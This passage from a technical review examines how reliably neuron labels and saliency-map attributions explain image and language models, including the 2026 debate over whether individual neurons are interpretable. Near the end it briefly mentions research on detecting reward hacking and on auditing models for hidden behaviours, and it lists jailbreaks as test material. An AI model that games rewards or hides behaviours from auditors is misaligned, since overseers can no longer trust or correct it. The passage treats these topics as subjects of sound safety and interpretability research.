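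The counts are all higher for SUN2012 than for ADE20K, but the increase has no single cause. In both studies the researchers trained several types of network and kept the most accurate, so the network changed along with the data. InceptionV3 had reached only 51% accuracy on ADE20K. Snowy mountains also replaced conference rooms as one of the ten scene types, and seven of the 32 confirmed neurons have labels about snow and mountains, a category that the ADE20K network was not trained to recognise. The size of the gap also depends on the 80% cut-off, which Dalal and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. At 86% the counts would be 19 neurons for ADE20K and 22 for SUN2012, and at 90% they would be 12 and 19.

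Chance differences between training runs also affect the results. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) repeats the whole procedure on SUN2012 with the same type of network, as part of a study of computer-generated images. In the rerun, 25 neurons reached 80%, and 24 of them showed a significant difference. Neuron 61 was still labelled "cars", but neuron 41 changed from "pole, handrail" to "skyscraper". The researchers attribute the differences to retraining and describe the overall results as closely aligned. Still, the count fell by seven neurons with the dataset and architecture unchanged, which is more than half the gap of 12 between the two datasets. One rerun gives only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, but it suggests that Concept Induction works about as well on SUN2012 as on ADE20K, and not necessarily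 better.

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) ran a larger study with four network architectures and five sets of agricultural images. They replaced object lists with measurements of texture, edges and similar properties, and tested each link between a neuron and a property on held-out images. Of 48,013 links, 27.4% passed. The pass rate varied by dataset, from 19.2% for cassava images to 40.5% for sugarcane, and averaged 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones. These percentages aren't comparable with the counts for scenes, because both the descriptions and the test are different.

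### Why some confirmed labels failed a second check

Sen Sarma and colleagues used about 80 web images to confirm each SUN2012 label and about 20 others for the statistical test. On the smaller set, five of the 32 labels fell below the 80% threshold used to confirm them.

| Label | Target images firing the neuron, first check | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom, duvet | 85% | 65% |
| plant | 84% | 70% |
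| snow, mountain | 80% | 70% |
| skyscraper, river water | 80% | 70% |
| bed, pillow | 80% | 75% |

Selection is part of the explanation. A measured percentage reflects both the neuron's true rate and luck in the sample of images, so a cut-off favours labels whose samples happened to score high. Suppose a neuron fires on 78% of all images that fit its label. It has a better than one in three chance of reaching 80% on a sample of 80 images, and if it does, a new sample will probably give a lower figure. Labels that narrowly fail through bad luck are not checked again, so those errors are never found.

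The small test sets explain more. With 20 images, each one is worth five percentage points. For a true rate of 80%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{20}}\approx 0.09,$$

and the label has a 37% chance of scoring below 80%. Even if all 32 of the original percentages were exactly right, chance would push about three labels below the cut-off on average. Five is within the normal range. Across all 32 labels, the average fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%, so selection had inflated the first figures slightly.

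None of the 20 ADE20K labels fell below 80% on held-out images. Only one had passed the first check with 85% or less, compared with ten on SUN2012. The held-out sets were also larger than those for SUN2012, with 21 to 53 images per label.

The statistical test checks whether a neuron's activations tend to be higher on its target images than on images retrieved for other labels. Three SUN2012 neurons failed: the one labelled "plant", one of the two labelled "cars" and one of the two labelled "field". The failed "cars" neuron fired on 95% of the held-out target images but also on 73% of the other images, with almost the same average activation.

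### What a firing reveals about the image

The 80% rule ignores how often a neuron fires on non-target images, although both studies report this figure. Dalal and colleagues define it as the share of images retrieved with all other labels that activate the neuron. Sen Sarma and colleagues describe it as the share of a label's own images that activate a different neuron, but their numbers fit Dalal and colleagues' older definition. Beside each held-out non-target percentage, they give the neuron's median activation on non-target images. The median is zero in every row where the percentage is below 50 and above zero in every other row, as it must be if both columns describe the same neuron on the same images.

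This definition lets a reader estimate what share of a neuron's firings are correct, which Dalal and colleagues call precision and Huang and colleagues call recall. That share again depends on the base rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a crosswalk. The "crosswalk" neuron fires on about 81 of them and on about 211 of the other 900, so 81 of its 292 firings are correct, or 28%. If 100 of the images contain a fence instead, the "fence" neuron fires on 99 of those and 701 of the rest, so 12% of its firings are correct.

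| Label | Fires on target images | Fires on other images | Correct firings if 10% of images fit | Correct firings if 50% fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 81% | 23% | 28% | 78% |
| fence | 99% | 78% | 12% | 56% |

When the "fence" neuron fires, the probability that the image contains a fence rises only from 10% to 12%. Yet "fence" passed the web check by a much wider margin than "crosswalk", because a neuron that fires on nearly every image will pass for almost any label. In the 2023 version of the ADE20K study, the researchers also tested lower-ranked labels. Neuron 43 passed with both its first label, "central reservation", and its third, "mountain". It fired on 99% of the mountain images and 89% of the non-target images.

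The estimated shares of correct firings may be too low. A web image retrieved for "toilet" may well show toilet tissue, but the study counts it as a non-target image for the "toilet tissue" neuron. If the neuron fires on it, the study counts a correct response as a false one. The non-target images also come from searches for other neurons' labels, so they may resemble the targets more than ordinary photographs do.

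### Error margins

Dalal and colleagues propose reporting an error margin with each label, which is the share of non-target images on which the neuron fires. They calculate it at four activation thresholds. For "central reservation", the margin is 85% when any activation counts, 58% when only activations above a fifth of the neuron's maximum count, 20% above two fifths and 3% above three fifths. A user who counts only strong activations will therefore see fewer false alarms.

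A higher threshold also misses more true cases, which the published margins don't account for. For the "crosswalk" neuron, raising the threshold to two fifths of the maximum, or 4.36, reduces the margin from 28% to 1.5%. But the median activation on the held-out crosswalk images was 4.13, so more than half of them would fall below the threshold.

Requiring several neurons to fire together can remove many false firings while keeping most of the correct ones. One "skyscraper" neuron fires on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of other images. Four related neurons all fire together on 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of others. If one image in ten shows a skyscraper, the share of firings that are correct rises from about 17% for the single neuron to about 41% for the group.

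To test whether margins measured on web images hold on another dataset, the researchers paid crowd workers to add missing object labels to 1,050 ADE20K images. They then compared the two sources for 33 concepts at four thresholds. In 72 of the 132 comparisons, the neurons fired on significantly fewer of the ADE20K images. The researchers also pooled these 72 and found lower rates on ADE20K overall, with a p-value of about 0.0000006. But they had chosen those comparisons because ADE20K had lower rates in them, so the pooled result adds little. Some of the other margins were far too low. The "crosswalk" neuron fired above two fifths of the maximum on 1.5% of non-target web images but 9.8% of non-target ADE20K images.

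Dalal and colleagues also misinterpret the margin, which is the share of images without the concept that trigger a detection. For "buffet", which has a margin of 12.4% above a fifth of the maximum, they conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong. But if 1% of images show a buffet and the neuron fires on every one of them, about 92% of its detections are wrong. Anyone who builds margins into a tool for users, as *ConceptLens* (2024) does, would need to explain this difference.

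### When new data change the meaning of a neuron

Both scene studies derived labels from the same dataset they had used to train the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) kept one trained language model and changed only the text they used to interpret it. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded the 768 final-layer activations that represent each sentence as a whole. For each neuron in a sample, they then read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most.

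The top sentences for neuron 221 among questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset suggested a clear but different interpretation of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the team had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The team also ranked sentences along random directions, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets. A clear pattern in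 a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often resemble each other. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and the annotators differed widely in how many they found.

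Some patterns held in all four datasets. The team divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common from band to band. Depending on the dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none.

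Neuron labels in image networks can also depend on the dataset used to assign them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tests NetDissect, a method that labels a neuron by comparing where it responds in an image with the outlines of annotated objects. The researchers labelled the same neurons twice, once with the ADE20K dataset and once with Pascal. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly on at least one dataset, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons that detect two things could explain few of the changes.

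In the BERT study, a count of neurons with a clear pattern would have been high on every dataset, even though the patterns themselves changed. A similar success rate on new data therefore does not show that individual explanations still hold. Sen Sarma and colleagues showed that the procedure could again find labels that passed its own test on SUN2012. They did not test whether any particular label holds across datasets, because they changed the network as well.

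Concept Induction tests each label on web images from outside the original dataset, a safeguard that reading top sentences lacks. But the search retrieves only images that are supposed to fit the label. If someone labelled neuron 221 "questions about the meaning of songs" and tested it on more questions of that kind, the label might well pass, and the test would not reveal the dates or the briefcases.

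Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), the researchers tried to follow this advice by checking that the text that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of a mixed collection, though they acknowledge that the illusion could still occur. A more direct test for Concept Induction would be to keep the ADE20K network and label its neurons again using SUN2012 images. The two studies share nine of their ten scene types, so most of the labels should agree if they describe the neurons rather than the dataset.

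## Individual neurons re-examined in 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's project on neuron descriptions found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an estimate of roughly 90% for a recent language model. The two percentages do not measure the same thing, because the networks, the tools for describing neurons and the meaning of "interpretable" had all changed. Researchers at Transluce, another interpretability group, and in Anthropic's fellowship programme also reported in 2026 that single neurons are easier to work with than most of the field had assumed.

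### Why researchers moved away from neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it fires on several kinds of input that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, an introductory site, gives the traditional reading that cats and cars share no underlying feature, as far as anyone can tell, and that the neuron just happened to end up with both.

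Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore represent more than $n$ concepts by giving each one its own direction $d_i$ (of length 1). If concept $i$ is present with strength $c_i$, the layer's activations are $h=\sum_i c_i d_i$, and measuring them along the direction for concept $j$ gives

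$$d_j\cdot h = c_j+\sum_{i\neq j} c_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other concepts, which stays small if few concepts are present at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Most directions would involve many neurons, so each neuron would fire for many unrelated concepts. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, for example if a network represents only a few concepts but their directions don't line up with its neurons.

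If superposition is the cause, labelling neurons one by one won't work, and researchers first have to separate the concepts, for example with an SAE. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers. This revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

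Neurons in language models also scored poorly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Other evidence included the 2023 audit of GPT-4's descriptions and the finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still called polysemanticity widespread, though they also blamed methods that try to describe a neuron in a single pass.

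### Circuits built from neurons

Earlier researchers compared circuits made of SAE features with circuits made of neurons and found that the neuron circuits needed far more parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a Transluce study by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison on the same benchmark with two changes to the method for building the baseline neuron circuits.

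The benchmark tests subject-verb agreement. A model sees the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should prefer "are" to "is". Each sentence has a partner in which the number of the subject changes. There are four sentence templates, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used 300 pairs per template to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. Their score $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they replaced the activation of everything outside it with its average over a dataset and calculated

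$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit replaced. A faithful circuit scores close to 1. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, in which case the same ratio should be close to 0.

The first change was to the units treated as neurons. A feed-forward layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix, the down projection, to produce its output. Earlier work had used the coordinates of that output as "neurons", but each coordinate mixes many neurons, and nothing in the architecture encourages a single coordinate to carry a meaning. The activations before the down projection are different, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Using these activations instead made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

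The second change was in how neurons were ranked by importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original and averages the effect on $m$. This is slow, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed for each sentence, so a single backward pass gives the score. They used this simplification only to choose neurons and tested the circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

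The SAE circuits had lost their advantage over neurons on this benchmark, although they had not become worse. Agreement in four templates is a narrow task, however, and a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has a clear meaning. The team came closer to showing that in its second experiment, a repeat of a case study in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

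### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata's more ambitious essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the famous examples of superposition were misreadings. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In another early example, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be a way of storing the car feature for later layers. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

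When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, almost none of its neurons were interpretable. In Cammarata's version of the network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable. This version has the same size and training data as the original, but its architecture includes changes that other researchers designed to help deep layers learn. Because it is a different network, the new figure does not revise the old result for the original. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and found that its deep layers were still messy. This suggests that better tools for describing neurons can't account for the whole improvement, although the essay attributes part of the original problem to weak tools.

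Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the small versions should have the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, with one car neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against superposition as the cause in these networks, though that conclusion depends on what counts as a broad concept or a mixture. It also does not explain Gorton's extra curve detectors. Africa (2026) reports in *David Africa's Shortform*, a summary of the essay, that Cammarata's own SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

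### From topics to jobs in language models

In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most recent models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input $x$ and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

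$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x).$$

The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can fire strongly in both directions, or poles. Neurons in GPT-2 XL hardly go below zero, so there was no need to consider both poles in 2023. The new figure counts poles, which makes it look better than a count of neurons would. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have two jobs in total.

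The definition of a neuron's job matters even more. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Counting weak activations also widens the range of inputs attributed to a neuron. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing", and warns against treating it as precise.

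In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed with a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The study examined whether weak activations matter, how many functions a neuron has, and whether a description of a neuron can predict its behaviour.

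Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. This is a reason to give weak activations less weight than the 2023 audit did, since the audit counted any activation above zero as firing. The test did not measure whether the strong activations have simple meanings.

To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in a given context and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare "Tornado" mode. The older studies tested whether the texts that activate a neuron share a topic, whereas this one tested whether the neuron has the same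 function each time. A neuron could therefore respond to unrelated topics yet have a single function. The researchers still regard some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

A result like this needs a comparison with random directions, because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that causal methods, too, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Tigges and colleagues did run random-direction baselines alongside their analysis of modes.

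### Three tests of the new descriptions

For the Goodfire study, the descriptions were written by research agents, which can plan and run experiments on a neuron, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had only a few top excerpts to work from. The researchers scored the new descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, which makes the test easy, as it does in EleutherAI's detection scoring. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to rare firings. If the neuron fires in one passage in 100 and the judge is wrong on 5% of both firing and non-firing passages, only 16% of its predictions of firing are correct.

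The simulation test is similar to the stricter score that OpenAI had found too compute-intensive in 2023. The researchers removed a neuron, measured the damage to the model, and then substituted activations predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage. For example, if removing the neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were reversible, the predicted activations would reverse about 5.8. This is better evidence than a correlation because it gives more weight to activations that affect the model's output.

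For input synthesis, a model used descriptions of neurons to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that drives the neurons. But one very strong example doesn't show how precise a description is, because most other texts that fit it might not make the neuron fire.

### Reading a neuron by its output

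Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, changed the definition in another way by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. They interpreted this vector with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers. The lens finds a direction inside the model for each token in the model's vocabulary, so researchers can describe internal activity in words.

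One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In both cases it adds "John", although its inputs alone make it look like a good example of polysemanticity. In 2024, Choi and colleagues published automated descriptions of when neurons fire, and their description of this neuron does not mention John. A description based on inputs can therefore be accurate about when a neuron fires and still miss what it does.

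Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The John neuron, for example, fires on text about a hacker's tool and text about an apostle, but contributes only "John" in both cases. A critic could reply that the tool and the apostle share only a name, and that calling "John" one concept settles the question by definition. The shared name may be all that matters for predicting the model's next word, but this neuron would mislead someone looking for one that detects religious text.

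The study also examined two other objections to neurons. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, although earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer. Facts were indeed spread over many neurons, as many usually had to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider such facts distributed but still readable.

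Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by their top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers. As steering vectors, the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. In the 2023 audit, by contrast, using GPT-4's descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked little better than chance on most tasks. Shone and Dunlap used more information about each neuron and different models, so the improvement could have several causes.

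### Objections and replies

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, re-measured Goodfire's pruning result on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons had to remain. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token went up about twentyfold.

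| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12%. The router may matter too. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model,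 where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

These results show that an explanation of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one has a clear label. They don't show that individual neurons are hard to describe.

A second objection concerns the texts Goodfire used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents these were, and points out that people want interpretability mainly for surprising behaviour. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An explanation should also reveal more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does.

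The objection is strongest against the pruning result, which is an average. If one text in 1,000 were a jailbreak and pruning doubled the loss on those texts alone, the average loss would rise by only about 0.1%. The objection is weaker against input synthesis, which tests descriptions on newly written text, though that text is written to fit the description. It is weaker still against the work on outputs, because the model's weights fix the vector that a neuron adds, so the vector is the same on every dataset. Unusual text could still change when the neuron fires and what later layers do with the result.

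Other researchers doubt that legible neurons would explain complex behaviour. According to the account of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The technical study and the two Anthropic posts, which came out after these comments, offer more than a hunch about single neurons, but the applications in the second Anthropic post still fall far short of a full account of how a model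 works.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* reaches a less favourable conclusion about neurons. It proposes that a basic unit should explain a model's activity accurately and remain stable when the text changes. In tests on Gemma and Llama models, neither neurons nor learned features fully met both requirements. Goodfire uses a different criterion, which a neuron can meet by having an identifiable job, even if it isn't the best unit for reconstructing everything the model represents.

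Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells an interpretability product called Silico, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. However, Cammarata is arguing against conclusions he helped publish, and Goodfire's research doesn't depend only on neurons. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, uses probes. The commercial interest is still a good reason to want outside tests. The Qwen models are open, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

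### What an independent replication would hold fixed

| Measurement | Network | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Most generous measure | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| Cammarata | InceptionV1 with improved architecture | Last-layer neurons easily interpretable | 99–100% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One main job per pole | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Firing predicted against random text | 95% accuracy |
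| Shone and Dunlap | Language models | Two unrelated concepts added at once | About 1% of cases or fewer |

No two rows share both a network and a test. The most informative experiment would run the 2023 procedure and the new agents on both GPT-2 XL and a Qwen model. If the agents also succeeded on GPT-2 XL, the low scores of 2023 would have come mainly from the describing tool. If both procedures did well on Qwen and badly on GPT-2 XL, the difference between the networks would be the more likely cause.

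Everything else would have to stay the same in all four cases. The researchers would need to draw neurons at random from every layer and decide in advance whether to count neurons or poles. They would need one set of test texts, separate from those used to write the descriptions, that includes the unusual kinds testingthewaters lists. They would also need one rule for how strong an activation must be to count, ideally with results at several thresholds.

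The judgement of what counts as one concept is the hardest thing to keep consistent. Before they see any results, raters would need a written rule that settles cases such as "diy" and "John", and they should apply it without knowing whether they are looking at a neuron or a random direction. The score should also penalise descriptions that are too broad. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure, which could be its first outside test.

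## Tests of methods that highlight important inputs

A feature attribution explains a single prediction, unlike a neuron label, which covers every input a network might receive. For an image classifier, the attribution is usually a map of pixel scores called a saliency map. Nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary network, so researchers test the maps indirectly. They delete the pixels with the highest scores, plant a feature that the network has to use, or scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes. The best-known tests date from 2018, and their results were mostly unfavourable. Researchers have since found flaws in the tests, and some methods that did badly at the time now look better.

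### How attribution methods work

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each input feature changed slightly. For a class score $S$ and an input $x$, the simplest map is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$. If $S=3x_1+x_2$, the gradient is 3 for the first feature and 1 for the second, whatever the input. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input. At $x=(1,5)$ this gives 3 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Both maps are correct, but the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, while the product measures how much each feature adds to the score.

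A gradient can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input $\bar x$, often a black image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

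In the example, it gives 1, the full difference between the scores at 2 and 0. Among other gradient methods, SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which makes its maps coarse.

Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and record what happens to the output. LIME hides many random combinations of features and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the effect of adding feature $i$ to every possible set $A$ of the other features in the full set $F$:

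$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(A\cup\{i\})-f(A)\bigr].$$

If a network detects a dog whenever the ears or the tail is visible, hiding only one of them has no effect, so a method that hides one feature at a time gives both a score of zero. SHAP gives each half the credit because it takes a weighted average of a feature's effect over all sets of the other features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP software estimates this average.

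Researchers first judged these maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed why that is unsafe by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network. The edge detector's images looked strikingly like those from Guided Backpropagation. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird will easily conclude that the network relied on the bird, even though an edge detector can produce a similar outline.

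In a network with one convolutional filter, the resemblance arises because the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a plain region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

If a map correctly identifies the pixels that matter most to a network, deleting them should reduce its accuracy more than deleting other pixels. But accuracy may also fall just because the network wasn't trained on images with deleted pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore added retraining to the deletion test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In their version, called ROAR (remove and retrain), they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced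 the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new networks indicates a better map.

Random deletion shows how much retraining matters. An intact ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers deleted 90% of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the fall without retraining therefore came from the images being unlike those the model was trained on, not from lost information. In a toy dataset with 4 informative features out of 16, a ranking that deliberately put the informative features last also looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) had been removed.

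On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random deletion at every level and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two of its variants, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random deletion.

The worse-than-random result depends partly on keeping the signs of the scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three did slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change which scores are largest in size, so the improvement probably came from moving strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

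Part of the result also held for smaller images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on the CIFAR-10 dataset in which accuracy did not drop until the 70% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation were removed. Accuracy dropped sooner when Grad-CAM or any of three other methods ranked the pixels.

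Retraining removes one confusion but introduces another, because the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a network that uses only feature $x_1$. If the retrained network reaches the same accuracy with $x_2$, ROAR will reject a map that correctly identified $x_1$. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that duplicated information was a problem and hoped to detect it by deleting more and more pixels until every copy was gone.

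The shape of the deleted area causes a more serious problem. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random deletion, neither of which used information about the network.

| Pixels deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangular block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
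| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

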